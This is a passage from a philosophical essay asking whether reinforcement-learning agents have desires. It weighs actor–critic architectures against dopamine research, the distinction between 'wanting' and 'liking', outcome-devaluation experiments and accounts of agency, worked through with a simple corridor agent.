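The two proposals make different predictions in the corridor. With correct action values, moving right is worth 0.729 in square 1, 0.81 in square 2, 0.9 in square 3 and 1 in square 4, while a trained policy gives that move a probability close to 1 in every square. A brain cell that represented the value of moving right would fire more as the agent approached the coin, but a cell that represented the policy would fire at much the same rate throughout. Early in training, however, success raises both the value and the probability, so they are easy to confuse. The juice experiment doesn't distinguish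 them either, because a region that learned action values should also show errors mainly when people made their own choices.

Koszeghy and Passecker cite recordings in which cells in the dorsomedial striatum represent action values. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* describes the ventral striatum, the supposed critic, as a link between valuing options and selecting actions. If both descriptions are right, value representation and action selection are not fully separated between the two regions.

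The evidence that dopamine creates such values has mostly been indirect. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* points out that most earlier experiments either stimulated dopamine cells and measured behavior, or recorded value signals without stimulating them. Neither kind of experiment shows that dopamine produces the value signals.

Computer models still use the actor–critic division. In the simulations of *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, an actor–critic learner outperformed two methods that learn action values and needed fewer model neurons. Efficiency is a reason to consider a design, but the brain need not have evolved the most efficient one. The terminology can also hide the disagreement. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* assigns "action values"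 to the dorsal striatum in a model with an actor and a critic, but the learned weights that produce these values represent preferences among actions.

### A teaching signal without value

In the standard proposal, dopamine signals to the actor whether things went better or worse than expected. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a different dopamine signal in the tail (rear part) of the striatum in mice. It reflects how far an action differs from what the animal usually does in that situation, regardless of reward. For example, if a habit system gives a left turn a probability of 0.5, making the turn produces an error of 0.5, and once that probability rises to 0.9, the error falls to 0.1.

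The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to the left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. Correct choices earned water. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to the reward, as the standard proposal predicts. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. This response shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar tone. Changes in the mice's speed and angle of turning did not explain the decline.

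To test whether the dopamine signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice turned. The mice gradually became more likely to make that turn, though the light had no immediate effect on their choice. It also gave them no preference for the place where they received it. Destroying this region before training slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached.

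This signal alone can't teach an animal to seek reward, because in the corridor it would strengthen a move to the left as readily as a move to the right. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore modeled the mouse with an ordinary actor and critic, plus a habit system that learns to repeat whatever the mouse does. The actor and critic first find the rewarded choice, and the habit system then takes over producing it. In the mice, shutting down cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it consistently affected choices once the mice were right more than about 65 percent of the time.

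In the version of the model where the habit system takes over control, the original actor's preferences fade while the critic keeps its estimates. A well-trained mouse would then have one component that predicts water and another that makes the correct turn without representing water. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns*, the study's lead author, Marcus Stephenson-Jones, suggests that such an animal can bypass its value-based system. The habit still formed through the animal's earlier pursuit of reward.

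In The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw says that the evidence for this signal would be more conclusive if dopamine dipped when an animal withheld a predicted action, as it does when an expected reward fails to arrive. Stephenson-Jones replies that withholding an action often involves tensing muscles, which might itself produce a positive error. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, and researchers don't yet know how the two kinds of response are related.

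### How the division stands now

Other recent work casts doubt on the idea that a single reward error reaches every part of the striatum. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum of rats. In both regions, it tracked errors in predicting neutral stimuli as well as reward. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, found signs that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum combines a reward error with an action prediction error. This combination could help the region learn from actions that other parts of the brain have chosen.

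Lindsey and colleagues also found a problem with the usual account of the actor. Some cells in the dorsal striatum promote actions and others suppress them. In the usual account, the active cells are those that promote the chosen action and those that suppress its alternatives. A bad outcome lowers dopamine, which strengthens the inputs to active suppressing cells. The animal would then suppress the alternatives more and become more likely to repeat its mistake. To avoid this problem, they propose that the cells that promote the chosen action and the cells that suppress it become active together after the choice. Recordings of spontaneous behavior support the proposal.

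Koszeghy and Passecker suggest a different division of the striatum, in which the ventral region maintains goals, the dorsomedial region strategies, and the dorsolateral region actions. In their account, striosomes in all three regions send evaluations to the dopamine cells, while the matrix keeps the animal engaged in what it has selected. This partly returns to the 1995 anatomy, but the ventral striatum now does more than estimate reward.

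*What can clinical disorders involving the basal ganglia tell us*, a clinical review, still presents the simpler picture of a dorsal actor and ventral critic as one current model. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, researchers generally agree that prediction errors drive learning but disagree about how the brain computes them and what information they include. The evidence is much stronger for a rough division between evaluating and acting than for two neatly separate components that share one error.

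### The argument from human precedent

People have desires even though different parts of their brains contribute in different ways to evaluating outcomes and selecting actions. A system can therefore have desires even if its motivation is divided. This argument needs only a rough division, so it doesn't depend on whether the critic is in the ventral striatum. It would be in doubt only if the brain turned out to use the same machinery for both jobs, as a deep Q-network does.

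A divided system doesn't necessarily have desires, as a thermostat beside a forecasting computer shows. People may have desires because of how their parts work together or because of something else about them, and an artificial agent could be divided in the same way without sharing whatever gives people desires. The human case also doesn't settle where a person's desires lie, because someone who identifies desires with states of the reward system can accept that other regions select actions.

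The comparison works better for some agents than for others. In Dayan's model, evaluation affects how vigorously an animal acts now, and a hungry animal can change its behavior without retraining. An agent that has lost its critic has nothing comparable. It is more like the habit system of a well-trained mouse. But the mouse also has other systems that respond to thirst and to the value of water, so the fact that it wants water doesn't show that its habit system alone would want anything.

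In a related warning, Barto wrote in 1995 that it is "deceptive to identify the actor with an animal". The actor–critic architecture models one learning subsystem, and an animal probably has many, only some of which directly control its movements. An artificial actor–critic agent may therefore be more like one subsystem of a person than like a whole person. Nobody thinks that each of a person's subsystems has its own desires just because the person does.

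## What does the separation of wanting from liking show?

An actor and a critic perform two functions of desire: moving the agent to act and guiding what it learns. Neither is designed to perform the third, producing pleasure when the agent gets something. In people, this pleasure occurs so often with the motivation to get the thing that we tend to treat them as one. Experiments on rats suggest that the brain produces them separately, so a theory of desire may have to choose between them.

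The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have developed this idea since the 1990s. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they distinguish "liking", the process that typically produces conscious pleasure, from "wanting", the process that attracts an animal to something and leads the animal to pursue and consume it. They use quotation marks because either process can occur without conscious feeling, unlike liking and wanting in the everyday sense.

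"Wanting" is also called incentive salience. When a cue such as the smell of food has incentive salience, it grabs the animal's attention and draws the animal towards it, as well as signalling that food is near. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to two earlier psychologists. Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. Frederick Toates added that this power depends on the state of the body, so the smell of food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one.

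### Measuring "wanting" and "liking"

Researchers can measure "wanting" by how much an animal eats, what it chooses or how hard it works. These measures don't show whether the animal enjoys what it gets, so researchers measure "liking" by facial reactions. Human babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. A researcher can run a solution into a rat's mouth through a small tube and count these reactions on slow-motion video. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the taste, so its motivation doesn't affect the result.

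These reactions may be mere reflexes, since rats still make them after surgery disconnects the brainstem from the rest of the brain. But learning no longer changes the reactions in these rats, so researchers can check whether higher parts of the brain are involved by testing whether learning changes the reactions.

### Rats without dopamine

Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine can still walk, chew and swallow, but they stop eating and will starve beside food unless someone feeds them. If dopamine produced pleasure, they might stop eating because food no longer tasted good to them.

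To test this, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine cells and gave 10 others a harmless injection. They reported results only for the 12 injured rats that refused all food throughout the tests and lived on liquid delivered to the stomach. These rats had lost an average of 90 percent of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum and 74 percent in the nucleus accumbens. Three had lost more than 99 percent in both regions.

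The injured rats made as many pleasure reactions to sugar water as the healthy ones did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. In a second experiment, the researchers repeatedly gave rats a new sweet drink and then a drug that made them ill. After three rounds, both groups mostly gaped in disgust at the drink they had first enjoyed. The injured rats' reactions had changed through learning, so they were not just reflexes. In a third experiment, the sedative diazepam increased the injured rats' pleasure reactions to sugar, as it does in healthy rats.

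This is good evidence that rats can enjoy tastes with very little dopamine. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the rats learned to dislike a taste, not to like one. It still counts against the common-cause argument, on which the reward system's dopamine causes both action and pleasure, because at least one ordinary pleasure seems to have another cause.

### Eating and working without signs of pleasure

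The opposite separation is "wanting" without "liking". An electric current in the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, can make a rat eat eagerly. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein tested whether the current makes food taste better, as morphine does, by watching rats' reactions to tastes. The rats ate avidly when the current was on, but it didn't increase their pleasure reactions. If anything, they showed more signs of disgust. Berridge and Robinson suggest that the current activated the dopamine system and bypassed the systems for pleasure. That explanation is less certain than the result, because the current also affects many other systems.

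Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, found something similar in five people who had previously injected heroin. The volunteers had to press a lever 3,000 times to receive an injection of either morphine or a placebo. Each dose was available for a week. The volunteers didn't keep working for the placebo, but four of the five kept working for the lowest dose of morphine, 3.75 milligrams, even though the effects they reported from it were no different from the placebo's. They reported liking the drug only at the highest dose, 30 milligrams.

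The placebo result suggests that the volunteers weren't pressing just from habit or to see the light. But five people is a small group, and a person may fail to report a slight pleasure. If pleasure can be unconscious, as Carruthers holds, the low dose might have caused pleasure that the volunteers couldn't report. The experiment separates working for a drug from reporting that one enjoys it, which is a little less than separating "wanting" from "liking".

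### A lever that announced disgusting salt

In the salt experiment that Dayan discussed, rats short of salt preferred a flavor that had once accompanied it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (2013), Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Berridge used a cue that rats had learned to avoid. Whenever a certain metal lever slid into the cage, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

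The researchers then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe sodium shortage, which none of them had ever experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without salt water or sugar water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and began to sniff and nibble it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. The sugar lever was about as attractive as before, and the rats still ignored the third lever. Some days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever had lost much of its attraction.

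This experiment separated "wanting" from learned value, not from "liking". The rats were drawn to the lever that signaled salt water, even though everything they had learned about the taste was bad. More than 80 percent of them made pleasure reactions to the lever itself, and the rats also made pleasure reactions to the salt water when they were given it again later that day.

### Why stored values can't explain the result

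Suppose the salt water had a reward of −1 during training, and ignore discounting. The critic's estimate for the salt lever would fall to −1, and the policy would learn to avoid the lever. The rat has no experience with the lever overnight, so no prediction error changes either component. The next morning, the critic still has its stored, or cached, estimate of −1, and the policy still avoids the lever.

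Learning during the test would come too late, because the rats' behavior changed the first time they saw the lever. It also wouldn't explain why the salt lever became more attractive than the lever that signaled nothing. When the expected salt doesn't arrive, the error is 0 − (−1), or 1, which raises the salt lever's estimated value towards 0 but never above it, however often this happens.

Letting the reward depend on the body doesn't solve the problem either. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine cells in rats were less active than normal when the rats tasted salt, but became very active if the rats were short of sodium. A reward that changed in this way could correct the critic once the rats tasted salt again, but the rats in the lever experiment had not yet done so.

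Giving the critic and policy the body's sodium level as an input wouldn't help, because they, like Dayan's rats, would have had no chance to learn how to respond to a shortage. A general increase in energy, which some theorists attribute to dopamine, would only make the rats flee the lever faster.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, propose that the brain adjusts a learned value at the moment when the animal meets the cue. For cases like salt, the adjusted value is

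Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and κ (kappa) is a positive number that reflects the body's current state. If the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose a shortage of sodium raises κ to 10 and nothing of value follows the salt. With a natural logarithm, the lever's value becomes −1 + 2.3, or 1.3. For ordinary hunger, Zhang and colleagues multiply r by κ instead, but this could not make the salt lever attractive, because a negative r multiplied by a positive κ is still negative.

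The formula describes the change but does not fully explain it. Something has to raise κ for the salt lever and not for the others, so the rat must have remembered what the lever predicted as well as how unpleasant it was. A critic that stores only the number −1 does not retain this information. Robinson and Berridge therefore propose that the rats remember the salty sensation, which the brain re-evaluates according to what the body needs. This memory is a small piece of a world model, and neither a cached critic nor a cached policy contains it.

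### How far the separation goes

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and that the exceptions often come from artificial interference with dopamine or from disorders such as addiction. The salt experiment fits this view quite well. Although the researchers used injections, the injections imitated a natural need, and "wanting" and "liking" rose together.

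The same paper accepts that wanting and liking can separate in people. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce how much more of a food or drug people say they want, but not how much they say they enjoy it. Interfering in this way is a reasonable method for finding out whether two things have different causes, but it doesn't show how often wanting and liking separate in everyday life.

*Wanting what hurts*, a 2025 rat study, reports another case of interference. Stimulating certain cells in the amygdala made rats attracted to something that hurt them. The paper presents this as a possible laboratory model of addiction but acknowledges that no addicted person has ever had this kind of stimulation.

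Opioid addiction is a harder case for the theory. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026) discusses critics who cite brain scans of people addicted to heroin. According to these critics, a 50-milligram dose made the participants euphoric but had no effect on dopamine in the striatum. Robinson and Berridge reply that the scans took place only a day after the participants' last dose of methadone, when tolerance might hide the effect. The scans are also insensitive, since dopamine may have to increase fivefold to change the measurement by 10 percent. Two studies of other opioids, in people who weren't dependent on them, did find an increase in dopamine. The heroin result casts some doubt on the claim that dopamine explains why people crave opioids, but it supports the theory's other claim, that pleasure doesn't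 depend on dopamine, because the euphoria apparently occurred without a dopamine increase.

Researchers also dispute whether dopamine carries the temporal-difference error. When a cue predicts food, some rats approach the cue and others go to where the food will arrive. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, reports that the dopamine response moves from the food to the cue only in the rats that approach the cue. In the others it stays with the food, even though they have also learned that the cue predicts it. Blocking dopamine prevents rats from learning to approach the cue but leaves the other behavior intact. If dopamine carried only a prediction error, these results should be the same in both groups. If it also makes cues attractive, it drives the animal's behavior immediately, which the error in an artificial actor–critic agent never does.

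### An agent with hunger and hedonic value

"Wanting" is attraction to a thing, and it changes with the body's needs. Its most obvious match in an artificial agent is the policy's preference for some actions over others, which also moves the agent whether or not any reward follows. But the corridor agent's policy only favors a movement. A closer match would be a value that the agent adjusts to its present needs and then uses to choose.

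The reward the agent receives is the obvious match for "liking", because it arrives when the agent gets something. But in the corridor, the reward is a fixed number that only drives learning, and Butlin's conditions for valence seem to require more than that. An agent might instead calculate a separate hedonic quantity that depends on its own condition.

Cos, Cañamero and colleagues built a simulated agent of this kind in *Hedonic Value* (2013). It has three drives (hunger, fatigue and curiosity) that grow over time, and it can eat, rest or interact with an object. The actor and the critic are separate neural networks that both take in the strength of each drive and the actions that nearby objects make possible. The agent usually performs the action the actor rates highest, and it learns from the temporal-difference error in the normal way.

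The unusual part is the reward, which the agent calculates from the change in its drives. If we leave out a factor for how often the agent meets objects, the formula is

r = (d_before − d_after) · u / |d_after|

Here d is the list of drives, |d_after| is their combined size after the action, and u is the direction from complete satisfaction to the agent's new state. Because of u, relieving a strong drive gives more reward than relieving a weak one. Suppose hunger is 0.8, fatigue is 0.2 and curiosity is 0. Lowering hunger by 0.1 gives a reward of about 0.13, while lowering fatigue by 0.1 gives about 0.015.

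The agent learned sensible priorities. In the easiest environment, its actions matched its strongest drive as little as 20 percent of the time at first and 72 percent by the end, even though it still made a fifth of its decisions at random.

If an engineer disabled this agent's actor and fed the agent by hand, the formula would still produce a positive hedonic value, much as the rats without dopamine still enjoyed sugar. If the engineer instead turned off learning and set the hedonic value to zero, the trained actor would still choose to eat when hungry, which would be "wanting" without "liking". The design thus separates the two roles, at least in function.

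"Hedonic value" may be a generous name, however. If hunger is the only drive, a meal that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 has a reward of 0.125, while one that lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2 has a reward of 0.5. The same amount of relief earns a larger reward when the agent is less hungry, whereas people tend to enjoy food less as they get full, as Cos and colleagues themselves observe.

The agent would probably fail the salt test as well. It can change its choice as soon as its hunger changes, but only because its training repeatedly started it with random levels of each drive. If it had never been hungry during training, its networks would have had no experience from which to learn how to respond to hunger. The agent has a large set of habits for different bodily states, whereas the rats responded to a need they had never experienced.

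### Desire with pleasure built in

Carruthers thinks pleasure is more central to desire than this comparison suggests. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he argues that desiring something means representing it as pleasant. When we consider a swim, we imagine it, the brain's valuation systems respond with some degree of pleasure, and this pleasure becomes part of how we represent the swim. On this view, pleasure represents adaptive value, so a desire can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. If so, the fact that a critic's estimates can be wrong would not be an objection to locating desires there.

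Desires also include an urge to move, which Carruthers (2023) treats as a separate component in *On Valence*. He explains that the brain's appraisal of a situation produces the urge and the pleasant or unpleasant feeling separately. If a bear approaches, the appraisal of danger makes us feel bad and also prepares us to run, but the bad feeling doesn't cause the preparation. On this account, a trained policy has at most something like the urge. An agent that imagined outcomes and evaluated them before choosing would come closer to having desires.

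The salt experiment fits this account, since the rats seem to have evaluated a remembered taste according to their present needs, and they showed pleasure reactions to the lever as well as approaching it. The rats that ate under electrical stimulation are harder to explain, because they pursued food without any sign of added pleasure.

Carruthers addressed such cases in *Liking versus Wanting*, a draft that he later abandoned. It argues that "wanting" without any expectation of pleasure is a goal or an intention. For example, someone taking a break from writing may start another game of solitaire despite being bored with it and having decided to stop. The draft also distinguishes such goals from habits, which are tied to particular movements and are usually easy to interrupt. An addict who can't inject a drug may be just as satisfied to snort it, and becomes upset if there is no way to get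 it. This distinction is another reason not to equate "wanting" with a stored policy.

The draft's account of where such goals come from is less convincing. It suggests that a cue creates the goal of getting something because that thing was rewarding in the past, but the salt had never been rewarding to the rats.

### One system or a bundle?

On one interpretation of these experiments, desire is the "wanting" system, and pleasure usually follows when we get what we want. The rats without dopamine are evidence for this view. They enjoyed sugar but would have starved beside their food, so it would be odd to insist that they wanted to eat.

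But "wanting" in this sense is narrower than desire. It typically comes in bursts when an animal meets a cue for a reward, or when a person imagines one. Someone can want to visit Japan next year without feeling drawn to anything now. The 2026 paper on opioids focuses on people who sincerely resolve to give up a drug and relapse anyway, perhaps after seeing something that reminds them of it. If all desire belonged to the "wanting" system, their resolution wouldn't express a desire, although it seems to express one of their strongest.

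Alternatively, ordinary desire is a bundle of motivation, pleasure and learning, which usually occur together but have partly separate causes. This view fits more of the evidence, because it lets us say that the stimulated rats had one part of what we normally call wanting food and the rats without dopamine had a different part. Carruthers also concludes, in a draft, that the everyday notion of desire covers more than one kind of state, since we apply it to both longings and goals.

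A bundle needn't give each part equal weight. We are more willing to say that a rat wants food if it eats eagerly without enjoyment than if it enjoys the taste but never tries to eat. This suggests that an artificial agent's policy matters more to its desires than its critic does. But that does little to support the claim that the trained corridor agent has desires, because its policy can't start pursuing something it has always avoided when it comes to need it, as the rats did when they saw the salt lever.

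## What does a world model contribute to desire?

The rats that approached the salt lever seem to have remembered what it led to. A world model contains this kind of information, but a stored value or a habit does not, which might suggest that an agent needs a world model to want anything. A desire is for something, which philosophers call its content and usually take to be a possible state of affairs. If Nora wants to have tea, for example, she gets what she wants only if she has some.

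The corridor agent's policy assigns a move to each square, and its critic assigns a number. Only the world model represents what a move will lead to. If wanting the coin requires representing it as something the agent could get, the world model is the obvious source of that representation.

### Why state values can't choose an action

The critic's values can't guide the agent's behavior on their own. They rank the squares but don't show which move leads to which square, so the agent also needs a model for that.

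We can prove this by imagining a second corridor with the controls swapped, so that the command "left" moves the agent right. Every square is as far from the coin as before, so the values under the best policy are the same in both corridors, but the best command is "right" in one and "left" in the other. A rule that chose commands from the state values alone would choose the same command in both corridors, so it would be wrong in one of them.

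The missing information is P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent that has this information, along with a prediction of the reward r for each step, can calculate the value of each action:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

The sum covers every possible next state. In the corridor, each move has only one possible result, so the sum has a single term. If the floor were slippery, a move right from square 3 might succeed only 80% of the time and otherwise leave the agent where it was. With the same state values, that move would be worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.882 instead of 0.9.

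The reward term is as necessary as the probabilities. In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) give the simpler rule of taking the action that leads on average to the state with the highest value. This works for them because they attach rewards to states. In the corridor, the reward comes on entering square 5, which itself has a value of 0, so an agent following the simpler rule would turn back from square 4, just before reaching the coin.

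A deep Q-network doesn't need a world model because it learns the value of each action, Q(s, a), directly from experience. But each value combines what the action leads to with how good that result is, and the network can't easily revise one without the other. Psychologists can test for this limitation in animals.

### Outcome devaluation

In the outcome devaluation test, experimenters train an animal to perform an action for food, then separately make the food unattractive to it. They then let the animal perform the action again without giving it any food. An animal that was acting to get the food should now perform the action less, while one that was acting from habit should carry on, because nothing has weakened the habit. The experimenters withhold the food during the test because otherwise even an animal acting from habit could learn from the unpleasant result.

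In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. When no food was available, the rats averse to the earned food pressed the lever less than the others. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats had apparently learned that pressing the lever was worthwhile and also which food it produced.

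A related test changes what an action achieves instead of what the result is worth. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that an animal presses the lever less once experimenters start giving it food whether or not it presses. The two tests correspond to Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson's two criteria for goal-directed action, which *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behavior, summarizes. The animal must show that it knows how its behavior is related to the outcome and that it wants the outcome.

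The results also depend on the amount of training. According to *Investigating habits*, animals respond to devaluation in this way if they have not kept practicing the task long after learning it. With longer practice, they can form habits that persist after the outcome has lost its value. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) links sensitivity to devaluation in people with model-based learning.

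However, an animal that keeps pressing may not be acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the devaluation is too weak. In the corridor, lowering the coin's worth from 1 to 0.5 would be too weak. Even an agent that planned every step would still walk to the coin, since 0.5 is better than nothing, just as an agent with a fixed policy would.

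### A coin worth −1

A stronger devaluation shows how the agents differ. Suppose someone makes the coin worth −1 after training. In agents with a world model, the model's predicted reward for entering square 5 also changes to −1, but the critic's estimates and the policy don't change. This is like making a rat averse to a food while it is away from the lever it presses to get that food.

The frozen policy walks to the coin as before. It has no input that carries the coin's new worth, and learning is off, so it will do the same in every later episode. A deep Q-network would also walk to the coin the first time, because its action values still come from the old reward. (A policy in a large neural network may be less rigid than the corridor's, since researchers have found signs of planning inside some networks built without a separate model.)

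Another agent might use the model to look one step ahead and then rely on the critic's old values. In square 1, moving right is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729, while moving left leaves the agent where it is and is worth 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656, so it moves right. It continues through squares 2 and 3 for the same reason. In square 4, it predicts −1 for moving right and 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, for moving left, so it turns back. In square 3, the old value of square 4 leads it to move right again. It will move back and forth between these two squares for as long as the critic's values stay the same.

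A planner that searches to the end of the episode does not use the old values. From square 1, the shortest route to the coin is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × −1, or −0.729, and any plan that avoids the coin is worth 0, so the planner does not head for the coin.

| Agent | Choice in square 1 | Choice in square 4 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Right | Right | Takes the coin |
| One-step look-ahead with old values | Right (0.729 against 0.656) | Left (0.81 against −1) | Paces between squares 3 and 4 |
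| Planner that searches to the end | Any plan that avoids the coin (0 against −0.729) | Any plan that avoids the coin (0 against −1) | Never sets out for the coin |

Looking further ahead helps only if the search reaches the coin. An agent that looked three moves ahead from square 1 and then used the old values would still set out, because three moves to the right end in square 4, where the old value gives a total of 0.729. Programs such as AlphaGo also search part of the way and then use learned values, so having a model doesn't guarantee that an agent will respond at once when an outcome changes.

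Rats, like the one-step agent, can set out for a reward and then hold back. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a session in which the sequence earned sugar water, the rats received an injection that made them ill, either immediately or six hours later. Only the immediate injection put them off the sugar. In a test the next day without sugar water, the rats that had been injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often.

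In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again in a cage without the chain or lever. In the test, these rats performed the first action less than those that had tasted only water. The one-step agent would not change in this way. If someone placed it in square 5 to collect the bad coin, the values of squares 2, 3 and 4 would stay the same, and it would still set out from square 1. The rats performed the first action less without any further practice, which suggests that they had a representation connecting that action with the sugar water. Each group had only eight rats, but the pattern matches Dayan's example, where hunger changed instead of taste.

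### Acting for a reason

The planner avoids the coin because it predicts that taking it would bring a reward of −1, and it would choose differently if it predicted something else. The frozen policy's move to the right has a different kind of explanation, which is how training shaped the policy, because the policy doesn't use any information about what moving right will achieve.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model to search forward have a further form of agency, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons. On this view, the corridor planner's prediction about the coin is a reason it acts on, though a very simple one.

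The one-step agent has a reason of this kind for turning back in square 4, because it predicts the bad coin. In square 1, it also predicts that moving right leads to square 2, but square 2 seems worth reaching only because the agent still gives it the value it learned when the coin was good. A person might similarly set out for a favorite café and remember halfway there that it has closed, but unlike the agent, they usually wouldn't set out again after turning back.

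*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the essential property of agency is the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. The frozen corridor policy would then not be an agent, let alone one with desires. This requirement seems too demanding if it excludes creatures that learn flexibly from rewards without comparing possible futures. It also makes it harder to explain how model-free learning can produce behavior that looks purposeful.

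### Can training give a policy content?

On the opposing view, a policy can have a goal because of how it came to exist, even if no component represents that goal. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) develops this idea from Dretske's theory of agency, which it illustrates with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view, and because of this correlation, learning connects the state to pecking. On Dretske's theory, the state now represents red pellets, and pecking is an action governed by thought.

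Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that labels images, also meets Dretske's conditions. It learns to produce the label "panda" when its internal activity correlates with pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. AlexNet learns by comparing each of its labels with the correct one. A reinforcement learner's actions, unlike AlexNet's labels, affect what it encounters next, and it learns to choose actions that lead to later reward. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it has learned to produce outputs selectively through a process sensitive to their instrumental value.

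An agent can learn from the outcomes of its actions without a world model. In Monte Carlo control, for example, an agent records the total reward that followed each action in each state, averages these totals over many episodes, and then favors the actions with the highest averages. It never predicts the next state, but the totals it learns from depend on which states its actions lead to. According to Butlin, planning with a world model isn't enough to make a system an agent. A system that only plans, using a model supplied by its programmer, isn't one because it hasn't learned anything.

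On this theory, therefore, the frozen corridor policy is an agent with a goal, since its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. A perfect copy wouldn't count as an agent if an engineer made it by training a network to imitate the policy's moves. Butlin compares this with theories on which a biological function, such as the heart's, depends on a history of selection. Training preserved the policy's tendency to move right because moving right led to reward, and this history sets the standard by which its later moves succeed or fail.

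But it is not clear what that standard is. The agent's training history is consistent with pursuing the coin, the reward or the right-hand end of the corridor. Once the coin is worth −1, walking to it is a success if the goal was the coin but a failure if the goal was reward. Butlin's theory seems to favor reward, because it explains the agent's outputs by their contribution to reward over an episode.

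Adding a world model can make the content of a desire more precise, but only if the model represents the relevant distinctions. The corridor model has an entry for square 5 and a predicted reward, but no separate entry for the coin in that square. To plan for the coin rather than the place, the agent would need a model that represented the two separately, so that it could predict what would happen if someone moved the coin.

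The two views conflict less than they first appear to, because Butlin explicitly doesn't offer an account of what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or of the difference between goal-directed and habitual behavior. A training history may give an agent something it can fail at, while a model lets it represent what success would be. Most of our own desires seem to involve both. An agent with only the training history has a goal in a real but limited sense, and I doubt that this is enough for it to want the coin the way Nora wants tea.

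### What preferences are for

It may be a mistake to start from desires like Nora's, which are about possible states of affairs. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett starts from a simpler state, a preference, which ranks the actions available to an organism according to its condition and surroundings. Its purpose is to make the choice of actions efficient. An animal can use its body in many incompatible ways, each with different benefits and drawbacks in energy, time, risk and other respects. When the animal is short of water, drinking should move up the ranking. Comparing such different benefits requires a common scale, which Spurrett calls utility.

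Philosophers who study the evolution of minds have paid more attention to beliefs than to desires. Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs, and takes model-free reinforcement learning as proof that preferences can exist without belief-like states. An agent can use temporal-difference learning to learn which action is better in each situation, and behave efficiently, without representing how one state follows another. Beliefs without preferences would give an animal no basis for choosing one action over another.

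We might object that beliefs and desires seem useless without each other, since a desire for a snack won't send anyone to the pantry unless they believe there are cookies in it. Spurrett replies that things we now use together may have appeared at different times. For example, someone patented a process for storing food in tin cans more than 40 years before general-purpose can openers existed.

Spurrett also admits that model-free agents may depend on knowledge their designers supplied. A program that learns chess usually receives the position of every piece, so it doesn't have to tell a bishop from a pawn by looking. The corridor agent likewise receives the number of its square. Animals have to work out such things for themselves, and doing so may require something like beliefs.

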